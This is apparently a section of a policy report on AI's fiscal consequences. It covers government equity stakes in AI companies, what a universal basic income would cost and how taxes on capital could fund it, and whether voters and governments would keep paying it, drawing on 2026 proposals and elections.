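### Control, and the regulator as shareholder

The US government already owns parts of private companies. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* reports that the Trump administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen, in some cases by converting federal loans into shares. The law professor Avi-Yonah (2026) argues in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* that a stake created by Congress would be more transparent and accountable.

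Under the Sanders bill, seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose directors, who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. At most four commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for cause. CEPR doubts that these rules would keep the president from influencing the commission, citing a recent Supreme Court decision on the president's power over agencies. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, warned against nationalization and called the plan a "stupidity tax".

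Non-voting shares would remove most of this risk, but they would also remove the public voice in how companies develop AI that Bearer-Friend and Polcz want. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, likewise argue that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. The choice between voting and non-voting shares depends on whether the aim is revenue or control. If the aim is only revenue, voting rights add little, and directors who put other goals ahead of profit would lower the fund's value.

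Even if the government's shares carried no votes, its regulators would still have a reason to care about the share price. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said that a stake would leave the government "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off", according to The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*. Suppose a safety review delays a new model and takes $100 billion off the developer's value. A public fund that owned half the company would lose $50 billion. A 21 percent corporate tax already gives the government a smaller interest of the same kind, but no daily share price shows the loss in future tax revenue.

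Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public ownership stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. The Sanders bill would bar the fund from rescuing failing companies, though a later Congress could still rescue them with other money.

### The offers on the table in 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and pay the proceeds to citizens. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested that leading AI companies each give the government a 5 percent stake, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), industry supporters had discussed stakes of 1 to 5 percent, and President Trump welcomed the idea of a partnership with the public.

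Trump's officials differ on what to do with the shares. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favors a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that the 2025 tax law created for children. Anthropic has said it is exploring a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on the AI sector. Mollenkamp (2026) wrote in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

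### Owning the wrong companies

Most of these plans would hold shares only in AI companies. If those shares fell by 80 percent, the $816 payment in the table would drop to $163. A bigger danger for a government that wants insurance is that AI succeeds but other companies earn the profit. Growiec and colleagues expect income to move from AI software to computing hardware and robots, and competition could pass much of the gain to the businesses that use AI. A fund that owned a slice of every large company, as in Garman's proposal, would share in the income whichever of them earned it, but would miss companies that stay private. Dynan and colleagues caution that buying into private companies early would be complex and would bring prominent losses as well as gains.

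## What universal income payments would cost and what could fund them

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person without a work or means test. A government that wanted to start one soon would need taxes for most of the money, because a public fund would have to be worth more than three years of national output to pay every American $1,000 a month. Dynan and colleagues consider a payment of $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person. Paying it to about 343 million US residents would cost over $5 trillion a year, or 16 percent of GDP. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest, and about as much as it collected in fiscal 2025.

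The gross cost overstates the burden, because people who pay the tax also receive the payment. A family of three whose taxes rise by $45,000 and who receive three payments are no worse off. This offset is large while most taxpayers are ordinary workers, but shrinks once income goes to a few owners. If the richest tenth of people paid the whole tax, they would get back only a tenth of the payments, and the net cost would still be over 14 percent of GDP.

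### What the 2026 budget forecasts cover

Faster growth would bring in more tax, and several groups of economists estimated in 2026 how far that revenue would go. Dynan and colleagues start from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056, then add four AI-boom scenarios, with tax and benefit laws unchanged. The last row is a variant of the fourth scenario.

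| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 39 points of GDP lower |
| 2. Unequal gains | 0.5 points | None | Top fifth, as wages and capital income | 49 points lower |
| 3. Job losses, with new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | Top fifth, as wages and capital income | 49 points lower |
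| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Top fifth, as capital income only | 49 points lower |
| 4, with gains in top wages too | 1 point | 6% | Top fifth, as wages and capital income | 94 points lower |

GDP ends up 35 percent above the baseline in the fourth scenario and 16 percent above it in the second, yet debt falls by the same amount in both because the extra income in the fourth is taxed at a lower rate. Households in the top fifth pay an average federal rate of 25.9 percent. For the new capital income, Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of 10 percent on investments that earn only the normal return and 28 percent on the rest, then lower the average from 19 to 15 percent to allow for evasion. If top earners' wages shared in the gains, debt would fall to 81 percent of GDP, below today's level. In the fourth scenario as written, it reaches 126 percent, which Gordon and Patel point out would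 be higher than at any time in American history.

These savings could not pay for a UBI, because most of them come from benefits lagging behind incomes. Of the 39 points in the first scenario, 30 come from spending growing more slowly than GDP and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. Social Security, for example, raises retirees' benefits in line with prices, so retirees fall behind workers when wages grow faster. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let this happen for 30 years, since it has kept most other spending roughly stable relative to GDP for decades.

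Yale's Budget Lab found a similar pattern over a shorter period. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* describes the lab's May estimates, in which productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year with full employment holds debt at about 100 percent of GDP in 2035, compared with 118 percent in the baseline. If many people leave the labor force and the government gives them $5,500 a year each, debt reaches 108 percent. If it gives them $42,000 each, the average value of retirement benefits, debt reaches 112 percent, which eliminates two thirds of the reduction from the baseline.

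In July the lab's John Iselin and Ryan Nunn estimated that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue in 2030 by up to $216 billion. According to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), the gain would be about twice as large if labor kept its 2026 share of income. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* compares the $216 billion with a forecast 2030 deficit of $2.2 trillion. Split equally among residents, $216 billion comes to about $630 each.

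Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, are economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. They find that a once-in-a-generation productivity boom could cut the yearly deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent by 2036, but that the side effects of AI could take back more than half of this. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, lists the estimates behind those side effects:

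- 6 million fewer people working, in the more disruptive cases
- 3 million more people of retirement age, because AI improves medicine
- about $60 billion in extra interest on the federal debt by 2036
- over $350 billion in extra defense spending across the decade, if AI sets off an arms race

Income would also move from wages to capital, which the government taxes less. The remaining saving would be around 2 percent of GDP a year, an eighth of the cost of a $15,000 UBI.

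None of these studies models the loss of most jobs. In the worst case in Dynan and colleagues' paper, 6 percent of workers lose their jobs. If labor's share of income started at 60 percent, it would still be about 44 percent after 30 years, because wages stay flat while the economy grows.

### A budget for an economy without most jobs

A simple identity shows what the missing case would require. If the government balances its budget, then as shares of GDP

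g + b = τ_L × s_L + τ_K × (1 − s_L)

where g is all other spending, b is the payments, s_L is the labor share, and τ_L and τ_K are the average tax rates on labor and capital income. The capital rate counts every tax that owners pay out of capital income, including sales taxes on what they buy with it.

Suppose wages have fallen to 20 percent of GDP and the government taxes them at an average rate of 25 percent, which raises 5 percent of GDP. The universal income payments cost 16 percent of GDP, and other spending is 25 percent, about what American governments at all levels now collect in tax. The government therefore needs another 36 percent of GDP from taxes on capital income, which is the other 80 percent of GDP, so the average tax rate on capital income has to be 45 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

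| Assumption changed | Average tax rate capital must bear |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Labor share is 60 percent, as now | 65% |
| Labor share is 5 percent | 42% |
| Real output doubles and the payment stays at $15,000 | 35% |
| Payments go only to adults, at $12,000 (11 percent of GDP) | 39% |
| Social Security checks shrink by the amount of the payment | 41% |
| Taxes also have to close a deficit of 6 percent of GDP | 53% |
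| A quarter of capital income is out of reach | 60% |

In the second and third rows, the required tax rate on capital is lower when wages are a smaller share of income. The government has to collect 41 percent of GDP in both cases, and because wages are taxed at only 25 percent, capital has to make up the shortfall. When wages are a smaller share, the shortfall is smaller and there is more capital income to cover it. A government that introduced the payment today would raise taxes on wages as well, and a uniform rate of 41 percent on all income would be enough. Once most income goes to capital, the government has little choice but to raise most of the revenue from capital.

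A 45 percent rate is three times the federal rate that Dynan and colleagues expect on new AI income. With capital taxed at 15 percent, taxes on capital would raise 12 percent of GDP in this economy and taxes on wages 5 percent, which wouldn't cover other spending even without the payments. A 45 percent rate is also high enough for lost saving and growth to matter, and if one country acted alone, part of its tax base would move abroad.

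The last row is the most likely to be true. If replacing worn-out chips and robots took 20 percent of GDP, which is plausible for equipment that goes out of date in a few years, owners' real income would be 60 percent of GDP instead of 80, and the tax rate on it would be 60 percent even with no evasion.

The estimate for other spending could also be too low. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where governments pay for health care and education out of taxes. In its main scenario, machines take over a further 5 percent of private-sector tasks and 2.5 percent of tasks in public services, and output grows by 12 percent. The deficit then grows by nearly 1 percent of output if public services expand as fast as households want, and shrinks by 1.5 percent of output if governments freeze the amount of services. Services could grow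 by 7.3 percent without changing the deficit, but households would want them to grow by 11.3 percent.

Most of the budget shortfall comes from lower tax revenue. The EU takes about 37 percent of labor income and 20 percent of capital income, so each point of income that moves from workers to owners costs about 0.17 points of revenue. The loss is only 0.8 points in the main scenario. But if the labor share fell from about 52 percent today to 20 percent, the loss at the same tax rates would be about 5.5 points, not counting the cost of a basic income.

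### Which taxes could supply it

A government could combine several taxes instead of taxing all capital income at one average rate. To raise the 36 percent of GDP in the first row, it could tax economic rent at 50 percent, which would raise 8 percent of GDP if rent is a fifth of capital income. A 30 percent consumption tax would raise another 20 percent if consumption is two thirds of GDP, though some of that would come from workers and from people spending their payments. A 12.5 percent tax on the ordinary return to capital would raise the remaining 8 percent. A public fund that owned a tenth of all capital could supply that last 8 percent instead if it paid out everything it earned.

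This mix depends on owners spending their income. If they reinvested so much that consumption fell to a third of GDP, the consumption tax would raise 10 percent and the tax on the ordinary return would have to be 28 percent.

The consumption tax also reduces the payment's buying power. If prices rise by the full 30 percent, $15,000 buys what about $11,500 bought before. Raising the payment to $19,500 would restore its buying power but cost nearly another 5 percent of GDP. In the first version of the mix, covering that cost would raise the tax on the ordinary return from 12.5 to 20 percent. Advocates of a UBI funded by consumption taxes should therefore state what the payment is worth after tax.

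### How capable AI would have to be

The identity takes the capital share as given. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI must become before capital income is large enough to fund a payment of $12,000 to every adult, or 11 percent of GDP. In the model, the government receives

Θ × (1−c) × R

as a share of GDP. R is capital's share of income, c is the part of it that running costs use up, and Θ is the part of the remainder that the public captures through taxes or ownership. R rises as AI gets better at the 42 percent of tasks that machines can do.

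Nayebi sets Θ, the public's share of AI profits, at 14.5 percent, based on the effective federal corporate tax rate, and c at 60 percent, based on estimates of OpenAI's margins. Under these assumptions, the payment becomes affordable when AI is 5.6 times as productive on those tasks as pre-AI automation. If the public captured a third of AI profits, the threshold would fall to 3.2 times.

The first threshold is impossible to reach. If costs take 60 percent of capital income and the government captures 14.5 percent of the rest, it gets 5.8 cents of each dollar. To collect 11 percent of GDP, capital would have to earn 190 percent of GDP. The thresholds that Nayebi gives for the Swedish and Norwegian corporate tax rates are impossible for the same reason. No level of AI capability is enough in this model unless the public captures at least 27.5 percent of profits. If it captures one third, capital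 has to earn 83 percent of GDP, which is high but possible. The correction strengthens Nayebi's conclusion that capability alone won't make broad payments affordable.

Deducting the 60 percent in running costs makes the payment look harder to fund than it is, because that money becomes income for chip makers and power companies, which governments can also tax. Without the deduction, a 14.5 percent capture rate would be enough once capital earned 76 percent of GDP. But the model also assumes that all revenue from capital goes to the payment, which would leave only taxes on shrinking wages to fund schools, pensions and defense. Nayebi's smaller benchmark, payments worth 5 percent of GDP, is therefore a more realistic goal for a government that keeps its present tax rates.

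### Fixed or rising payments

If a universal payment stays at $15,000 after inflation, its cost as a share of GDP falls as the economy grows. At 6 percent growth, output doubles in 12 years and the cost falls from 16 to 8 percent of GDP. With further growth, the tax rate on capital required by the identity falls toward 25 percent, the rate needed to fund other spending alone. If the payment instead rises with GDP, its cost stays at 16 percent of GDP and the required rate stays at 45 percent.

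Growiec and colleagues would tie the payment to total output or the capital stock, because a payment fixed in dollars would soon be irrelevant in a growing economy. At 3 percent inflation, it would lose a quarter of its buying power in ten years. The payment should at least keep up with inflation, and whether it should also rise with output depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to prevent poverty, $15,000 in constant buying power would work as well in a rich economy as in today's. But if the payment is meant to replace wages as the source of most people's share of national income, one that rises only with inflation would leave recipients with a steadily smaller share, just as a falling labor share does now.

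Tying a universal payment to wages would be the worst choice. Governments often index benefits this way, and in normal times it keeps recipients level with workers. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues' European model, wages rise by 2.8 percent while output rises by 12 percent. Benefits tied to wages therefore shrink as a share of output. This offsets the whole worsening of the deficit, but at recipients' expense. If AI made wages fall, the payments would fall too.

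A compromise would fix the payment's buying power and add a share of any revenue above what the budget needs. Recipients would have a guaranteed minimum and some claim on growth, and the government wouldn't have promised a share of an AI boom that might not happen.

### Existing benefits and the cost of living

Replacing existing programs could reduce the cost, but by less than their full budgets if recipients are to be no worse off. Social Security costs about 5 percent of GDP. Abolishing it would lower the required tax rate on capital from 45 to 39 percent, but the $15,000 universal payment would replace less than two thirds of the average retirement benefit. Reducing each retiree's annual benefit by $15,000 instead would leave retirees no worse off and save about 3 percent of GDP, as in the table.

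There is even less room to fund a universal income by cutting programs for poor people. Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, cited by Dynan and colleagues, found that a universal income would send a much larger share of its money than existing programs do to households without children, elderly members or disabilities, and more to middle-income households than to poor ones. Someone whose rent subsidy and medical care are worth $25,000 a year would lose by trading them for $15,000 in cash. Health insurance programs would probably cost more, because many Americans would lose employer coverage along with their jobs.

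The payment could buy more if AI makes goods cheaper. Suppose a recipient spends half of the $15,000 on rent and half on everything else, and AI halves the price of everything else. The same purchases now cost $11,250. But AI can't add land in city centers, and landlords who know that everyone has an extra $15,000 can raise rents. A 50 percent increase would cancel the gain.

Indexing could make this worse. Suppose the government ties the payment to a price index in which housing counts for a third. If rents rise by 50 percent and other prices fall by half, the index falls by 17 percent and the payment drops to $12,500, although the recipient still needs $15,000 to live as before. An index based on what recipients buy would avoid this. Allowing more building, or taxing land values to help fund the payment, would deal with the rents directly.

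### When jobs go before the revenue arrives

The identity describes an economy that has finished changing. Universal payments could be harder to finance during the transition, because wages disappear from the tax base immediately, while the capital income that replaces them may not be taxable for years.

If AI replaces a worker who earned $60,000 and paid a quarter of it in tax, the government loses $15,000. If the whole $60,000 becomes capital income and the government collects 15 percent of it, $9,000 comes back. Paying the worker $15,000 then leaves a shortfall of $21,000. If the firm and its AI suppliers spend the money on new servers and deduct the cost immediately, the government collects no extra revenue at first and the shortfall is $30,000. For ten million displaced workers, the shortfall would be $210 billion to $300 billion a year, less than 1 percent of GDP.

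A rich government can cover support for ten million people who have lost their jobs, but it can't easily cover a universal payment introduced at the same time. The universal payment would cost over $5 trillion a year from the start, and only 3 percent of the money would reach those ten million people. This is the best argument for starting with support for displaced workers and making it universal only when most people need it.

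Unemployment insurance is the obvious place to start because it already exists and officials don't have to decide whether AI caused a layoff. It usually pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. That is too short for someone whose whole occupation has gone, and many gig workers don't qualify. Longer benefits usually make people search less urgently for work, but that matters less if there are few jobs to find. Economists today also take seriously the concern that a universal basic income would lead people to work less, but this too matters less as employers need fewer workers.

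*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) outlines another temporary scheme. The government would add a surcharge on the concentrated AI profits of large firms and use the money for refundable tax credits for low-wealth households in occupations exposed to AI. It would track how much of the gains from AI reach workers' pay and how concentrated the profits are, and run the scheme only when those indicators turned bad. This would cost far less than a universal payment, but it depends on the profits arriving in time, and the leading AI developers have made little or no profit so far.

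ITIF (2026) considers this problem unlikely. It calculates that annual US tax revenue would fall only if the labor share dropped from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year, whereas the share has fallen by an average of 0.1 points a year over 73 years. Even then, growth would restore the lost revenue by the second year. This is reasonable evidence against an imminent revenue collapse, but it is less informative about funding payments, because a government could collect as much as last year and still have nothing extra for people who had lost their wages.

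A government could also borrow until the revenue arrived. Borrowing 5 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds 50 percentage points to the ratio of debt to GDP if the interest rate equals the economy's growth rate, and US debt is already about 100 percent of GDP. Fast growth would reduce the debt ratio only if interest rates stayed low, but CBO expects rates to rise about as much as productivity growth does. Other rich countries have little more room to borrow. The OECD expects its members' debt to reach about 150 percent of output in 2036, and estimates that an AI boom that raised employment would lower this by only 10 points, according to The Financial Express.

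Whether such borrowing is sustainable depends on the taxes that follow it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* simulates governments that pay a universal income. Those with adequate taxes stay solvent, and some use their surpluses to build a public share fund. If the tax base is too small to support the same income, government debt grows faster than the economy, regardless of who owns the machines. A legislature that started universal payments on borrowed money would therefore have to pass taxes on capital at the same time, and later legislatures would have to keep them.

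## Whether voters and governments would sustain the payments

Any later legislature could cut a universal payment or repeal the taxes that fund it. Two theories of why governments redistribute income make opposite predictions for an economy without wages. One predicts that the typical voter's income would fall so far below the average that a majority would vote for very high taxes on owners. The other holds that governments share income with people whose work and taxes they need, so people who lost their jobs would also lose their bargaining power.

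### Counting votes

Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published the best-known version of the voting theory in 1981. In their model, people vote on a single tax rate for all income, and the government pays out the revenue in equal amounts. People who earn less want a higher rate. The voter with the median income decides the outcome, because no other rate can win a majority against the one that voter prefers.

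In a simple version, the median voter's favorite rate is

τ = (1−m) / (1−m+e)

where m is the median voter's income as a fraction of the average, and e is the percentage by which total income rises when the share people keep rises by one percent. This is the Saez-Stantcheva formula for capital taxes, with m in place of the value that society puts on an owner's dollar.

Suppose the average income is $100,000 and the median voter earns $70,000, which is close to the American ratio. Raising the tax rate by one point costs this voter $700 and adds $1,000 to the payment, a gain of $300. But if e is 0.5 and the rate is already 37.5 percent, people respond by earning 0.8 percent less, which lowers the payment by $300 and cancels the gain. The voter therefore prefers a rate of 37.5 percent. If the median voter's income fell to a tenth of the average, the preferred rate would be 64 percent. With no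 income, the voter would want 67 percent, the rate that raises the most revenue.

This forecast assumes that elections decide tax law, that people vote on redistribution ahead of other issues, and that most of them own little capital. It also assumes that owners keep their capital in the country. If capital could move abroad easily and e were 2, even a voter with no income would want a rate of only 33 percent.

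### What governments need from people

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the spread of voting rights in 19th-century Europe by the threat of revolution. The poor could threaten the elite only occasionally, so a promise of future benefits would not have satisfied them, since the elite could break it once the danger passed. Giving them the vote made the promise believable. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found something similar in two centuries of tax records from 20 countries. Governments raised taxes on the rich most sharply around the two world wars, when they were conscripting millions of ordinary people. Rising inequality and wider voting rights explained much less.

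Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this reasoning to AI in a 2025 essay, *The Intelligence Curse*. They compare AI to oil, which lets some governments prosper while neglecting their people. Dynan and colleagues quote Trammell and Patel, who worry for the same reason that political power will follow economic power.

Strikes give workers less leverage as labor's share of income falls. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, a strike that halves the amount of work cuts output by 34 percent when labor earns 60 percent of income, but by only 3.4 percent when labor earns 5 percent. A $15,000 payment to everyone costs about 16 percent of GDP, so in the second case, owners who feared only a strike would find it cheaper to endure one than to fund the payment.

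Strikes are only one source of leverage, though. People can also vote, riot and refuse to serve in the army. The argument is much stronger if machines also replace soldiers and police. It also assumes that courts and elections would not long outlast the conditions that produced them.

### What oil states do

Countries that live on oil revenue are the nearest existing test, since their governments need little work or tax from their citizens. The results vary widely. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it saves most of the money for the public. Equatorial Guinea found oil in the 1990s under a president who had ruled since 1979. It became one of the richest countries in Africa per person, yet about three quarters of its people were below the national poverty line in a 2006 survey.

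The Gulf monarchies are a harder case for both theories. They give citizens public jobs and subsidies and charge them little or no income tax, but do not let them vote on these policies. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending in 2011, as uprisings spread through the region. In 2020, after oil prices fell, it ended a cost-of-living allowance and tripled its VAT to 15 percent.

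In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work but get no share of the oil wealth. The governments share it instead with citizens, whose labor they hardly need. The simplest bargaining argument implies the reverse. The ruling families' fear of unrest among citizens seems to matter more than their dependence on labor. This is some reason to expect governments to keep paying people without jobs, but a weaker one if those people also pose no threat to those in power.

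Oil states are an imperfect guide, and economists still dispute whether oil itself weakens democracy. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well, but because most Norwegians still work and pay tax, it offers little evidence about whether democracy would survive if nobody needed its citizens' labor.

Alaska's annual payment to residents from its Permanent Fund is the closest thing the United States has to a universal income. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of Alaskans opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. But when oil revenue fell in 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the payment, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators could pay less than the formula in the law. Cutting an equal payment hurts the poorest most. Alaska has no income tax, and most residents would have lost less from one that raised the same money, so the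 median-voter model would have predicted the tax. The payment has been popular enough to survive, but its size depends on each year's budget.

### Pensions and the record on inequality

Retirees are the best evidence against the argument that people need bargaining power from working and paying taxes to keep public support. They don't work, many pay little tax, and rich democracies support them generously. They vote in large numbers, and nearly everyone expects to become one of them.

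Dynan and colleagues write that Americans see Social Security and Medicare as benefits that workers have earned, which gives those programs a protection that other federal benefits lack. A universal payment in an economy without wages could not rely on that protection. Attitudes might change, however. Dynan and colleagues cite German research in which long-term unemployed people became much happier with their lives when they reached retirement, apparently because nobody expected them to work any longer. If hardly anyone worked, living on a payment might carry no more stigma than living on a pension.

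The record of redistribution gives the median-voter model limited support. Lane Kenworthy and Jonas Pontusson studied rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s and found that redistribution rose most where inequality before taxes rose most, largely because unemployment benefits and other existing programs paid out more without any new vote. The results were different where governments had to decide. For example, the top US income tax rate fell from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988, while inequality was growing, and it is 37 percent now.

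One explanation is that rich people and organized interests influence policy more than the median voter does. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policies with opinion surveys and found that the views of average Americans had almost no independent influence on which ones became policy. Later researchers pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, so the result depends on the few where they disagreed.

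Another explanation, from Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok, is that people with modest incomes oppose high taxes because they hope to earn more later. That hope would fade if work no longer paid, so voters might want more redistribution than in the past.

### Promises that don't bind

A legislature cannot bind its successors. In 2017 Ontario began a basic income trial that was to pay about 4,000 people for three years. The Progressive Conservatives said during the 2018 election campaign that they would let it finish, but canceled it within two months of winning.

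A promise never to repeat a tax on wealth has the same weakness. Spain introduced a temporary tax on large fortunes for 2022 and 2023 and then extended it indefinitely. In California, supporters of a proposed one-time tax of 5 percent of billionaires' wealth, spread over five years, included the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. Dynan and colleagues report that the supporters drew on an estimate that a permanent wealth tax would raise substantial revenue. Investors notice this, and if they see a one-in-ten chance each year of a new 20 percent levy, they expect to lose 2 percent of their wealth a year, as they would under a permanent 2 percent tax.

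Legal devices can make the payments harder to repeal, and a small drop in the yearly chance of repeal matters over decades. A payment with a 5 percent chance of repeal each year has a 21 percent chance of lasting 30 years. Cutting the yearly chance to 1 percent raises that to 74 percent.

| Device | How a later government gets around it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | Repeals it or lets it expire | Congress let monthly payments for children lapse in December 2021, after six months |
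| Constitutional rule | Amends it, or cuts whatever it leaves unprotected | Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the payment |
| Dedicated fund | Changes what the fund is for | Ireland put about €20 billion of its pension reserve into failing banks |
| Individual accounts | Takes them over | Hungary moved nearly all private pension accounts into the state system in 2010 and 2011 |

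Dynan and colleagues expect public ownership to last longer than a tax, because a narrow majority can change a tax rate, while selling or giving up a stake would face larger legal and political obstacles. Individual accounts offer more protection, since taking money from an account with someone's name on it is more visible than trimming a budget line. That protection depends on people regarding the money as their own, so a government may find it easier to take back the strict version of universal basic capital, in which nobody can sell their claims.

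A dedicated tax protects a program only while the tax brings in money. Social Security relies mainly on payroll taxes, and the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget expects its reserves to run out in 2032, which would cut benefits by 24 percent if Congress did nothing. Falling wages would reduce payroll tax revenue and widen the shortfall.

Governments can also break a promise by letting inflation erode the payment. In 2010 Iran replaced subsidies for fuel and bread with a monthly payment of 455,000 rials to almost everyone, worth over a quarter of the median household's income at first. It kept paying the same number of rials for more than a decade, while prices rose many times over. A constitutional rule that fixed the payment's buying power would have prevented this, if judges could enforce it.

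Popularity sometimes protects payments better than any of these devices. Poland introduced a monthly payment of 500 zloty per child in 2016, at first mainly for families with two or more children, and later extended it to every child. Opposition parties that had criticized it kept it when they took office in 2023, and it is now 800 zloty. But popularity protects a payment only where elections still decide who governs. If the bargaining argument is right, countries should create funds, accounts and constitutional rules while people can still withhold their labor, just as Europe's poor won the vote while they could still threaten a revolution.

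### What people say they want

In a 2025 survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67 percent thought a future in which robots did most jobs would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity, while 21 percent thought it would be mostly good. Asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job, 31 percent a universal monthly payment and 6 percent no general help, while 24 percent weren't sure. Younger people leaned more toward jobs. So 70 percent wanted the government to guarantee some kind of income, but fewer than a third wanted it without work.

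People's attachment to work may be more than habit. In an experiment in a camp for Rohingya refugees, paid work improved mental well-being more than cash alone, and two thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay. The setting is unusual because people in a camp have little else to do, but that might also be true of people in an economy without jobs.

Polls from 2026 show strong concern about AI, but that concern doesn't readily imply support for payments. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make protecting US workers a priority, which could mean retraining, a ban on layoffs or a tax. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (CSAIP, 2026) describes a much larger survey that tested 79 policies, including taxes on AI, a sovereign wealth fund, "data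 dividends" and wage insurance, and gave respondents arguments for and against. CSAIP warns that some policies big enough to match the problem will struggle to win public support.

Cash trials provide little evidence about public support, because researchers survey the recipients and not the taxpayers who would fund the payments. Even recipients don't seem to start campaigning. In the largest American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and David Broockman and colleagues found little change in their political views or participation. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. The recipients reported greater well-being and worked slightly more than the comparison group, but the government didn't extend the trial.

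Voters have rejected basic income when asked to decide on it directly. About 77 percent of Swiss voters opposed it in 2016, and more than 60 percent of Hamburg voters opposed even a trial in 2025. Both places had plenty of jobs at the time, so these results are better evidence of whether voters would start payments early than of whether they would keep them after jobs disappear.

### American politics in late 2026

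Most of the American proposals to raise money from AI would spend it on jobs or on particular places.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Token-tax bill from Casar, Jacobs and Foushee | AI companies | People in newly funded jobs |
| Wyden's data-center plan | Data-center owners | Affected communities and displaced workers |
| Warren's call for an AI tax | AI companies, partly according to data centers' energy use | Workers |
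| Kelly's fund | AI companies | Workers and infrastructure |
| Sanders's wealth fund | Shareholders of AI companies | Everyone, through payments and public services |
| Trump's September suggestion | Companies that build large data centers | Local teachers and residents |

Only the Sanders plan includes a payment to everyone, so a politician can support taxing AI while opposing a universal income. A voter who prefers guaranteed jobs has good reason to do the same. The reverse position is also common among economists. Korinek and Lockwood, for example, would fund universal payments through general consumption taxes and exempt AI that businesses use.

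President Trump's remarks have been warm but vague. Michel quotes his wish that AI firms "give something back to the public." Chow's *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation* (2026) found few details behind a similar remark in July. In September, Trump more specifically suggested that companies pay bonuses to teachers and dividends to residents near their data centers (IANS, *Trump pitches dividends from AI data centres*, 2026). This is a good example of bargaining power that doesn't depend on labor, because companies need local permission to build.

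Voters have mainly used their power over data centers to refuse them, and a town that blocks a data center collects no tax or dividend from it. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers went against the industry in November. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45 percent of planned US data-center capacity.

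AI companies have endorsed taxes in general terms. OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital gains or corporate income, or new ones on automated labor, according to Bloomberg Government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a token tax. Part of his argument to billionaires is that if they don't support a good version of progressive taxation, they'll get "a bad version designed by a mob." But Osmonbekov reported that neither company replied when Fortune asked whether they supported the bills now before Congress.

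The industry's campaign money went to other issues. Gage counts $72.3 million from super PACs focused on AI, groups that can spend without limit on elections. About $27.9 million came from groups that want one light federal law to override state rules, backed by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other $44.4 million came from groups that want stricter rules or less industry influence, and Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit on that side. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the super PACs changing tactics before the vote because of a bipartisan backlash.

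The side that wants lighter rules did poorly. Its main network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, including the largest bet, the South Carolina Senate race (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Crypto and AI super PACs together spent about $250 million, and their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

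This is weak evidence against the fear that owners of AI can already buy the laws they want. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so most candidates the industry backed against them would have struggled anyway. The $250 million was also only about 0.014 percent of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, so owners could easily spend a hundred times as much.

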